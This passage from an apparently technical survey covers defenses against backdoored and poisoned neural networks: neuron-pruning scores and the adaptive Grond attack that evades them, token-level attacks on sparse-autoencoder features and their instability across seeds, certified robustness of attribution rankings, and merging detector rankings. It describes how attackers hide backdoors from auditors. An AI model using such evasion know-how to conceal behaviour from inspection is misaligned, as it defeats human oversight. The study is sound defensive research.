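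The method needs no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It cut average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 with u = 3, and from 97.5% to 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet with u = 5. Accuracy fell by about one point or less. The best u varied with the network design and was about 9 for one of them. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success, so the best u would be hard to find in practice.

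### One small layer ranked by all the scores

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the previous layer's output on a typical clean input is (1, 1). Each unit of output from neuron A or B adds 1 to the score of the correct label. Neuron C is unused. Neuron D carries a backdoor, and each unit of its output adds 5 to the score of the attacker's label. A perturbation may change weights and biases by up to 40%.

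| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Output on clean input | Harm from worst perturbation | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | (2, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.24 |
| B, ordinary | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| C, unused | (0.5, 0.5) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D, backdoor | (6, −4) | −3 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.21 |

Ranking by low activation ties C and D, so an inspector may start with C, which is harmless. The sensitivity score separates them because the perturbation raises D's weighted input from 2 to 2.8 and shrinks its bias from −3 to −1.8. D then outputs 1 and adds 5 to the attacker's label, while C stays at zero. The full method would fit masks, which would also favor removing D, since removing it does no harm on clean data. The amplification score ranks D first because of its large weights.

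The cutoff of Zheng and colleagues would nevertheless not flag D. Its score is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of the four, because D raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The rule is also limited in larger layers, because at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. With u = 3, the rule can flag at most a tenth of a layer's channels, so it must miss part of any backdoor that occupies more. A cutoff based on robust estimates, like those used for training examples, would remove this limit, but would not help if the backdoor channels had ordinary weights.

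### When the trainer knows the score

Liu and colleagues tested their ranking against a trainer who knew about it. In the resulting networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, violating the assumption that a backdoor stays in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The lowest-ranked neurons were now harmless. In the face network, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to lower attack success to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

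The remedy, which gave the paper its name, is to retrain the network briefly on clean data after pruning. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Network | Did the trainer know the score? | No defense | Retraining only | Pruning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | No | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Yes | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
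| Traffic signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Retraining on clean data helps against the informed trainer because that data now activates the backdoor neurons, so retraining changes their weights. The paper says that retraining alone works equally well against this trainer, but its speech result (52% against 0%) contradicts that. The ranking still did not recover, so an inspector following it would have started with decoys. The paper also offers no guarantee against a trainer who plans for the retraining as well.

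In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10 against all of these scores, then added Grond, an attack by a trainer who had planned for such scores. The table gives attack success rates in percent for a selection of these tests, with 5% of the training set poisoned by default.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-Pruning | Weight sensitivity | Channel amplification |
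|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 |
| Blended picture | 100 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Image warping | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Narcissus, clean-label | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 |
| Blended, adapted to spectral defenses | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 |
| Attacker trains the model (DFST) | 100 | 93.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Attacker edits the weights (DFBA) | 100 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
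| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 |

The DFST and DFBA rows show that control over training is not enough to defeat the two newer scores. Grond defeated them because its trainer had also planned for the scores. Concealment had little effect on Grond's accuracy on clean images, which was 93.4%, in line with the other attacks. Grond was designed with the channel amplification score in mind but also evaded the weight sensitivity score, which suggests that combining the two would add little protection against it. With only 0.5% of the training set poisoned, Grond's attack success was still between 84 and 91% after the scores were used.

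A better score might not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much their output changes when the trigger is added to an image. No real defender could compute this ranking, because it requires the trigger. For the ten older attacks they examined, pruning the top-ranked neurons removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. For Grond, the same pruning damaged accuracy on clean images. All these scores assume that a few separable neurons carry the backdoor, and Grond breaks that assumption.

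These numbers are quite uncertain. Fine-Pruning left the ordinary blended attack working on 3% of triggered images in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, 65% in those by Wu and Wang, and 100% in those by Xu and colleagues. All three used the same dataset and network design, but the amounts of poison and clean data varied, and other settings may have too. Differences this large make the middle rows of the table hard to interpret, but Grond survived every score at every poisoning rate tested. The survey by Abad and colleagues also describes Grond as well concealed, though all four of Grond's designers co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. Only 9 of the 183 defense papers in that survey reported how well the attacks they tested were concealed.

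### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a ranking of neurons can be hard to read even when it is honest. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by rewriting the activations h as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the function φ sets most entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. To see how the model represents a text, an auditor sorts the features by strength and reads the descriptions of the strongest ones.

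Someone who only writes the text can interfere with this list. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, allowed an attacker to replace or append a single token, which is a word or part of a word. They compared the k strongest features of two texts by

overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k

In some tests, the attacker tries to change a text's list. In others, the attacker tries to make the list resemble that of an unrelated text, or to switch one chosen feature on or off. The experiments used autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. For each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset, they used 200 pairs of texts, usually with a starting overlap below 0.30. One dataset paired harmful instructions with benign prompts.

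Li and colleagues conclude that such changes succeed in most of their scenarios without much effect on the language model's own activations. In their illustration, replacing one token doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. If k is 50 and the lists start with 10 features in common, this puts 10 more of the other text's features on the list. The measured averages probably understate the threat, because they include attempts at every position in the text, and a real attacker would keep only the best one.

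The test assumes that changing one token barely changes the meaning. This is doubtful for news headlines of 5 to 10 tokens, where one new word can change the subject, and the feature list should then change too. The stability of the model's own activations is better evidence of a fault in the autoencoder, because it suggests that the feature list changed more than the activations it describes.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting an autoencoder into a language model made adversarial prompts designed for the original model less effective, and that autoencoders with fewer active features had a larger effect. This finding concerns the model's response to a prompt, and a model could resist the prompt while the auditor still gets a misleading list of features.

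### Features that recur under another random seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the language model, the data and the data's order the same. They used an algorithm to pair each feature of one autoencoder with one feature of the other so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once with the features' encoder vectors (rows of W₁) and once with their decoder vectors (columns of W₂). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

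By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design that penalizes the total strength of the features was more stable than the newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

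Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. An auditor who relied on one run would therefore miss features that another run would have found. Reading both Pythia lists would require examining about 52,000 distinct features instead of 32,768.

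Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in a new run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but they were not pure noise. Different runs can find the same small subspace but choose different axes within it, so comparing groups of features may show agreement that comparing single features misses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

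Keeping only features that recur could be a mistake for an auditor looking for backdoors. A feature that detects a trigger might well be rare and respond to a superficial pattern, and this filter would discard features of that kind.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* considers two ways of combining autoencoders. Bagging trains several from different starting weights and pools their features, including duplicates that recur across runs. Boosting trains each new autoencoder on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, so that it learns different features. Boosting suits an auditor who wants wider coverage, while bagging also shows which features recur.

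A feature that recurs across autoencoder runs is less likely to be a product of chance. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, nine independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But all the runs use activations from the same model. If the trainer has made the backdoor leave no distinct direction in those activations, all nine autoencoders will miss it, and their agreement will provide no reassurance.

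Analyzing a text with a private autoencoder trained from a new seed could help an auditor against an attacker who tailors the text to a published one. Testing this would require designing the altered texts against an autoencoder trained from one seed and analyzing them with one trained from another.

The low recurrence of features across training runs also makes it easier for whoever supplies the feature list to cheat. Suppose a vendor deletes an incriminating feature from its autoencoder, and an auditor trains a new one and finds that feature. This doesn't prove the vendor deleted it, because honest runs also disagree about more than half of their features. The auditor could check the list by repeating the vendor's run, but only if the vendor disclosed its seed, code and data order.

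### What a person would have to inspect

No person worked through a ranked list in any of these experiments. The neuron studies pruned automatically and then measured accuracy and attack success, and the autoencoder results come from computed overlaps, matches and machine-written descriptions. Success at pruning is weak evidence about inspection because wrongly pruning a neuron does almost no harm, while wrongly flagging one wastes an inspector's time. The channel amplification rule with u = 3 could flag up to 480 of the 4,810 neurons in an 18-layer network. A full-time inspector would need about a year to read the 131,000 features of the Llama autoencoder at one minute each.

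A backdoor neuron would be difficult to recognize even at the top of the ranking. People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a neuron responds only to the backdoor's trigger, nothing in a clean dataset will activate it, and an inspector using that dataset could not tell it apart from an unused neuron.

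## What can be certified about the ranking an explanation gives?

People also rank the pixels of an image or the words of a text by attribution, and look at the top of the list to learn what the model relied on. A change to an image that is too small to see can scramble the pixel ranking while the network still classifies the image correctly. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) cites three papers that demonstrated this, including *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019). The attacker here alters only the input and needs no control over the training data or the weights.

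Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) observed in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that the standard way of training a network to resist altered inputs protects its prediction but does not make the explanation robust. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical certificates of the explanation's robustness.

Some certificates guarantee that the ranking stays the same when someone alters the input. Others guarantee that the prediction stays the same when the network receives other features in addition to the top-ranked ones. Researchers call both properties "stability", but neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose a picture shows two identical wheels, and either is enough for the network to predict "car". A tiny change to the picture could move the top rank from one wheel to the other without affecting the prediction. An attribution method that marks the center of every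 picture gives a stable ranking whatever the network predicts.

### Measuring how much a ranking changed

The usual measure is top-K overlap, introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues and applied to learned features in the previous section. For attributions, it counts the items that stay in the top K after a change. Here is an example with six pixels.

| Pixel | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
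|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 5 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 3 | 0.55 | 4 |
| D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| E | 0.50 | 5 | 0.80 | 2 |
| F | 0.40 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 |

With K = 3, the top pixels are A, B and C before the change and B, E and D after it. They share only B, so the overlap is 1 out of 3. With K = 4, the overlap is 3 out of 4. The measure depends on the inspection budget, and it ignores how far an item falls. A dropped from first place to fifth and C from third to fourth, but for K = 3 each counts as one lost pixel. The measure also ignores how close the old and new top pixels are in the image. If the most important pixels form a line one pixel wide and the line shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap is zero, although a person would see almost the same map.

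A defender wants to know the smallest overlap that any permitted change could produce. Trying attacks gives only an upper bound on this minimum, because a better attack might reduce the overlap further. Levine and colleagues consider the exact minimum intractable for most modern networks, so they use randomized smoothing to prove a lower bound.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's output with its average output over many noisy copies of the input. For a classifier, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the network's label, repeats this many times, and reports the most frequent label.

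If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. When σ is large compared with the length of δ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network sees nearly the same mixture of inputs. If a label has probability p before the change, its probability afterwards lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. The most frequent label therefore cannot lose its place to any change shorter than

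R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the top label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived this radius in 2019. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.64. A change of length 0.25 would leave the top label with at least 78% and the runner-up with at most 22%.

The result holds for any network, but the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a finite sample. Jia, Cao and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9% in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Even if the network gives every copy the same label, the defender can conclude only that the label's probability is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ.

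Jia and colleagues extended the guarantee from the top label to the top k, which certifies a ranking of predicted labels, not of input features. On ImageNet with noise of σ = 0.5, the correct label provably stayed first under any change shorter than 0.5 for 46.6% of the test images, among the top three for 57.8%, and among the top five for 62.8%. More noise allows a guarantee against larger changes but makes the images harder to classify.

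These distances are smaller than they sound. They are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 color values. Nobody would notice if each of them changed by one brightness level out of 255, but that change moves the picture by 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5.

### A lower bound on the overlap

Levine and colleagues apply the same idea to a saliency map, which shows each pixel's attribution score as an image. The basic map measures how strongly the predicted class's score responds to a small change in each pixel. The existing method SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. If every pixel's score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothing bounds apply to its average score as they do to a label's probability.

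Let h[i] be the i-th highest average score, and let ρ be the greatest length the attacker's change may have. The theorem states that at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2K − i]

The factor of 2 is needed because the attacker can lower one pixel's score while raising another's. The rank 2K − i comes from counting. If fewer than i of the original top K pixels stay in the top K, then at least K − i + 1 have left and as many have entered. At least one that left must have ranked i or higher, and at least one that entered must have ranked below 2K − i. When the condition holds, no pixel ranked below 2K − i can overtake one ranked i or higher, so at least i of the original pixels stay.

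Suppose an image has ten pixels with average scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.75, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04. Let K = 5, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, so 2ρ/σ = 0.6.

| i | Score at rank i | Score after the reduction | Rank to compare | Score at that rank | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.25 | Yes |
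| 4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 6 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.55 | No |

No change of length 0.03 or less can remove more than one of the five pixels from the top five. The certified overlap falls to 3 at ρ = 0.06 and to 2 at ρ = 0.12. The last row compares a score with a reduced version of itself, so the condition can't certify all K pixels unless the score at rank K is exactly 0 or 1. Under the counting argument, one could instead compare with the next rank down, but that comparison also fails here because 0.32 is below 0.40.

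Sampling error weakens the bound further. With q noisy copies, n pixel values and confidence level p, every average score is accurate to within

c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q )

For a full-size ImageNet picture at 95% confidence, the 50 copies suggested for SmoothGrad give an error c of 0.395. The defender must allow for this error in both compared scores, so they must differ by at least 0.79 even without an attack. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031. In the ten-pixel example, an error of 0.395 would leave nothing certified, while 0.031 would still leave the overlap at 4.

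Ordinary SmoothGrad gave unsatisfactory bounds even with 8,192 copies, so Levine and colleagues developed Sparsified SmoothGrad. In each noisy copy, it sets the scores of a chosen top fraction of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it ranked in that top fraction. Averages range from 0 for pixels that never do to nearly 1 for those that consistently do, which creates the gaps that the theorem needs. A relaxed version sets only the top 1% to 1 and keeps intermediate scores for the other selected pixels, with results nearly as good.

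Sparsified SmoothGrad produced usable certificates on ImageNet, with K equal to a fifth of the pixel values and ρ = 0.03. The method doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it requires thousands of gradient calculations per image. The certificates rule out only a very weak attacker. With ρ = 0.03, someone changing color values by one brightness level each could alter only 58 of the 150,528 values. At this K, two unrelated rankings would share a fifth of their top items on average, so a certified overlap of 20% would be no better than chance.

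Other certificates guarantee an identical result. Levine and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues (2019) that computes a radius within which the gradient map does not change. The method works only for networks that are linear within small regions of the input. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* applies the top-k measure to the coarser maps that networks produce from their last convolutional layer. A workshop version of that paper gives an example from the GTSRB traffic signs in which all 15 top-ranked positions provably stay the same.

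### Certifying each pixel separately

An inspector cannot tell from a certified overlap of 80% which 80% of the pixels to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies pixels one at a time by treating attribution as segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Pixels in the top K% of the ranking are classed as "important" and the rest as "unimportant".

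The defender computes the ranking for 100 noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel falls in each class. If one class has a probability above a threshold τ, the pixel gets that class. Otherwise the method abstains. By the bound above, the class keeps its majority under any change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

because the probability cannot fall from τ to one half within that distance. The default settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 give R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. Anani and colleagues also report radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which correspond to noise levels of about 0.25 and 0.33 at the same threshold. All the guarantees have a confidence level of 99.9%.

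Abstentions can be useful to an inspector. If an attacker has altered the image by less than R and the defender certifies the altered version, any pixel certified as unimportant would also have been unimportant in most noisy copies of the original. An inspector could therefore skip those pixels and examine the important ones and those on which the method abstains, without missing anything the attacker had pushed down the ranking. This works only if the method rarely abstains.

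The certification procedure often abstains on many pixels. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. At the input layer, most methods that trace gradients back through the network had almost no certified pixels. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the most certified pixels at that layer. Most methods had fewer certified pixels as the radius grew.

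A useless explanation can also have a high certification rate. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, two gradient methods had the highest rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To check for this, the researchers arranged four pictures of different classes in a square and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct picture. The two methods did no better than random. When "important" meant the top 10% of pixels, RISE, LRP and a method that slides a blank patch over the image placed nearly all of these pixels in the correct picture. Deleting the certified pixels found by RISE or LRP at the input layer also caused the steepest fall in the network's confidence, which suggests that the network had been using them.

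Certification rates fell to zero when τ was 0.95, but this negative result reflects the sample size more than the attribution methods. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a pixel that lands in the same class every time has a proven probability of only 0.93, so no pixel could have passed. Anani and colleagues also conclude that this threshold needs more samples.

They note that more noise degrades the network's performance but do not measure the loss in accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to R = 0.10 could change about 650 color values by one brightness level each. That is more than the 58 values in Levine and colleagues' test, but less than 0.5% of the image.

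### Multiplicative Smoothing certifies the prediction

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, ask whether the top-ranked features are enough to explain the prediction. They divide an image into 64 patches, keep the highest-ranked patches and blank out the rest. In one of their examples, a network labels the full picture "goldfish" and gives the same label when only the top quarter of the patches is kept. Adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl", so the explanation would give a reader a poor idea of what determines the prediction.

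An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer unselected patches to the selected ones leaves the prediction unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing any r or fewer unselected patches from the full image leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking every possible addition to 16 selected patches would mean testing 2⁴⁸ images, or about 280 trillion.

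Multiplicative Smoothing avoids this by averaging the network's output over random masks that keep each visible patch with probability λ and blank it otherwise. If two versions of an image differ in d patches, the network's outputs on them can differ only when the mask keeps at least one of those patches, which happens with probability at most λd. Since each output lies between 0 and 1, the averages can differ by at most λd. The averaged output therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ with respect to the number of patches that differ.

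If the top class has an average output of g_A and the runner-up g_B, an attacker has to close the gap between them by lowering one and raising the other. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

r = (g_A − g_B) / 2λ

The defender calculates g_A and g_B from the selected patches alone for the incremental radius, and from the full image for the decremental radius. With λ = 1/4, g_A = 0.8 and g_B = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 1.4, so the guarantee covers one patch. If the gap stayed the same at λ = 1/8, the radius would be 2.8 and the guarantee would cover two patches. But the gap is likely to shrink, because the network receives less of the image.

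| λ | Patches visible on average, full image | Patches visible on average, top quarter only | Largest possible radius | Gap needed to certify one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |

At λ = 1/8, even a completely confident network can have a certified radius of at most 4 patches, or 6% of the image. For the incremental guarantee, that network would have to recognize the object from about two patches at a time. This helps explain why Xue and colleagues found larger decremental radii than incremental ones.

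The guarantee involves no sampling error. The proof does not require patches to be masked independently, so a single random number can determine the entire mask. If that number has 64 equally likely values, the defender can run the network on all 64 masks and compute the average exactly. The Gaussian noise used for saliency maps would not work here, because adding noise to a hidden patch's mask lets some of the patch show through.

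Xue and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet images and a collection of tweets, after retraining each network on randomly masked inputs. For 250 of the images, they also searched for additions that would change the prediction, and the radii they found often covered up to half of the input. The true radius lies between the certified value and the one found by searching, because a search can miss a smaller addition that also changes the prediction.

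Accuracy fell as λ decreased. ResNet50, a convolutional network, lost much more accuracy than the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, or the language model RoBERTa. The paper describes the drop in accuracy as small. In a 2025 follow-up, two of the same researchers and their colleagues write that smoothing strong enough for useful radii significantly degrades accuracy. They also note that the guarantee applies to the smoothed network. An auditor who has to explain a delivered model would therefore get a guarantee about a retrained copy that behaves differently.

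### Soft stability estimates a probability

That follow-up, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), replaces the guarantee about every addition with an estimate for random additions. The stability rate τᵣ is the probability that the prediction stays the same after adding a set of up to r unselected features, drawn at random from all such sets. A defender can estimate it for any network, without smoothing, by trying N random additions and taking the fraction that leave the prediction unchanged.

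Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of trials needed. If τ̂ is the observed share among N independent trials, then

Pr( |τ̂ − τᵣ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N:

N = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.1, so N = ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8. Jin and colleagues therefore use 150 trials. The number of trials does not depend on how many features the input has, but reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 15,000 trials.

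The paper also claims to certify hard stability, its name for the guarantee that no addition within the radius changes the prediction, but its theorem supports a weaker conclusion. If all 150 trials leave the prediction unchanged, the defender can say with 90% confidence that at most 1.5% of random additions would change it, so a harmful addition could still exist.

The stability rate also mainly reflects the largest additions. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select the top quarter, which leaves 147 unselected. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of these, and 98% of them add exactly three. A network that often changed its answer after a single addition could still have a high rate if larger additions tended to restore the original answer. The researchers mention a more cautious approach of estimating the rate for each size separately and reporting the lowest.

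The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. On images, LIME and SHAP, the two attribution methods that compare predictions on altered copies of the input, had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and all of the methods did better than random selections. The differences were less clear on tweets. The stability rate is therefore useful for comparing explanation methods, whereas the certified radii from Multiplicative Smoothing barely differed between them.

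Mild masking, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The theory partly explains the higher rate. If the paper's lower bound on the rate is 1 − B without smoothing, it becomes 1 − λB with smoothing, so a bound of 0.80 rises to 0.90 at λ = 0.5. This assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, and a higher lower bound does not prove that the rate itself has risen.

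### Why random additions do not bind an attacker

Jin and colleagues report that their certificates are stronger than those from Multiplicative Smoothing and remain informative at larger radii. However, their certificates cover most additions, while those from Multiplicative Smoothing cover all of them. They acknowledge this difference in their limitations, calling their certificates "statistical rather than robustly adversarial".

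Suppose one of the 147 unselected patches reverses the prediction whenever it is added, and no other patch has any effect. A random addition of up to three patches includes this one about 2% of the time, so the stability rate is 98%, but an attacker who can choose the patch succeeds every time. If the reversal requires one particular set of three patches, the rate is above 99.999%, and 150 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Hoeffding's inequality remains correct in both cases, but it applies to additions drawn at random, not to those an attacker chooses.

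Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its theorem covers every change within the radius, including the worst one. The defender draws the noise, and the stated confidence of 95% or 99.9% refers only to the error in estimating averages from those samples. The guarantee doesn't depend on secret randomness, as some defenses do, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the noise distribution.

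Multiplicative Smoothing's guarantee likewise holds for the worst choice of patches, though Xue and colleagues state it only for patches that appear or disappear. The same argument would protect the prediction if an attacker overwrote a few patches, because the mask hides an overwritten patch as often as any other. But the overwritten image might produce a different ranking, and the certificate would not prevent the attacker from moving an incriminating patch out of the top quarter.

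### Manipulated models and training data

Certificates for altered inputs do not rule out tampering with the network itself. Anani and colleagues list model manipulation, backdoors and data poisoning as separate ways to attack an explanation, and limit their guarantee to small changes in the input. Levine and colleagues' theorem holds for any scoring function with values between 0 and 1, including one designed by a hostile trainer. If a trainer has made the network's attributions highlight harmless pixels on both clean and noisy images, the certificate will correctly prove that those pixels stay at the top of the ranking.

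A certificate for a clean image does not cover the same image with a trigger added, unless the trigger is extremely faint. Changing a single pixel from black to medium grey moves an image by 0.87, about nine times the default radius in the pixel-level tests. An auditor with a triggered image could certify the ranking around that image, but this would show only that the ranking is insensitive to further small changes, not that the trigger ranks where it should.

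Poisoned training examples influence the weights before there is a network to certify, and every noisy copy of the input passes through those same weights. Certified data attribution, discussed earlier, allows for limited changes to the training set, but it ranks training examples, so it cannot certify a ranking of pixels or words.

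## Do several different ranking signals resist better than one?

An attacker who knows a detector can often push a poisoned example down that detector's list. If the defender ranks the same examples with several detectors and merges the lists, the attacker has to push the example down more than one list. How much this helps depends on the merging rule and on whether the detectors miss the same examples.

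Defenders usually merge ranks instead of scores because the scores have different scales. A squared distance can be in the thousands, while a p-value never exceeds 1. Merging ranks is known as rank aggregation, and most of the practical experience with it comes from search engines.

### Four rules for merging rankings

Three of the common rules sort the examples by their mean rank, their median rank or their best rank across the detectors. The fourth, reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), gives each example the score

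RRF(i) = Σⱼ 1 / (k + rⱼ(i))

where rⱼ(i) is the rank that detector j gives example i, and sorts by this score, highest first. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, set k to 60 after a pilot study, which also showed that the exact value mattered little. With k = 60, first place is worth 1/61 and tenth place 1/70, so no detector can decide the outcome merely by ranking one item first instead of tenth. On average, RRF beat the best single search system in their tests by 4 to 5%. The rule is still in use. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), it consistently beat a weighted sum of scores when the ranking models had very different score ranges. Neither paper tested it against anyone trying to hide an item.

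Suppose three detectors rank the 5,000 examples of a class, and people can inspect 188. Two detectors rank a poisoned example 5th and 10th, but the attacker has pushed it to 4,000th on the third. For simplicity, assume that the detectors rank all the other examples in the same order. The last column shows what happens if the attacker also pushes the example from 10th to 3,000th on the second detector.

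| Rule | Merged value for ranks 5, 10 and 4,000 | Approximate place in the merged list | Place for ranks 5, 3,000 and 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1,338 | 1,338th | 2,335th |
| Median rank | 10 | 10th | 3,000th |
| Best rank | 5 | 5th | 5th |
| RRF | 0.0299 | 40th | 128th |

Real detectors agree only partly about clean examples. If their rankings of these examples were unrelated, the mean rank would place the poisoned example about 430th, still far outside the budget. The best rank would place it about 15th, because each list would have a different top five. The median and RRF would place it at or near the top, since hardly any clean example would rank high on two unrelated lists.

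The mean fails because a single detector can move it by up to 1,667 places. The median tolerates manipulation of fewer than half the detectors. With 2m + 1 detectors, an attacker who controls m of the ranks leaves a majority untouched, so the median cannot fall below the worst rank that an untouched detector gave. An attacker who controls m + 1 ranks can put the median almost anywhere.

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can ruin it, and *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) applies this idea to merged rankings. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) defines it as the smallest share of corrupted rankings that shifts the merged order by a given distance, where the distance depends on how many pairs of items change order. An inspector needs a more specific measure, because moving one example from 10th to 200th reverses only 190 of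 about 12.5 million pairs but puts that example outside the set that gets inspected.

### Missed poison against false alarms

The median's drawback is that a majority of detectors must detect the poisoned example. If only one detector is sensitive to a certain attack, the others will outvote it. Cormack and colleagues make a similar point about majority voting in search, where many weak preferences can overrule a few much stronger ones. By contrast, RRF and the best rank let a single detector move an item up the list by ranking it highly.

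The best-rank rule produces more false alarms. Suppose a class has 125 poisoned and 4,875 clean examples, and three detectors with independent errors each flag 80% of the poisoned examples and 2% of the clean ones. The median rule corresponds to flagging every example that at least two detectors flag, and the best-rank rule corresponds to flagging every example that any detector flags. The last column assumes that people inspect up to 188 flagged examples in random order.

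| Rule for flagging | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Poisoned among those inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 100 | 98 | 95 |
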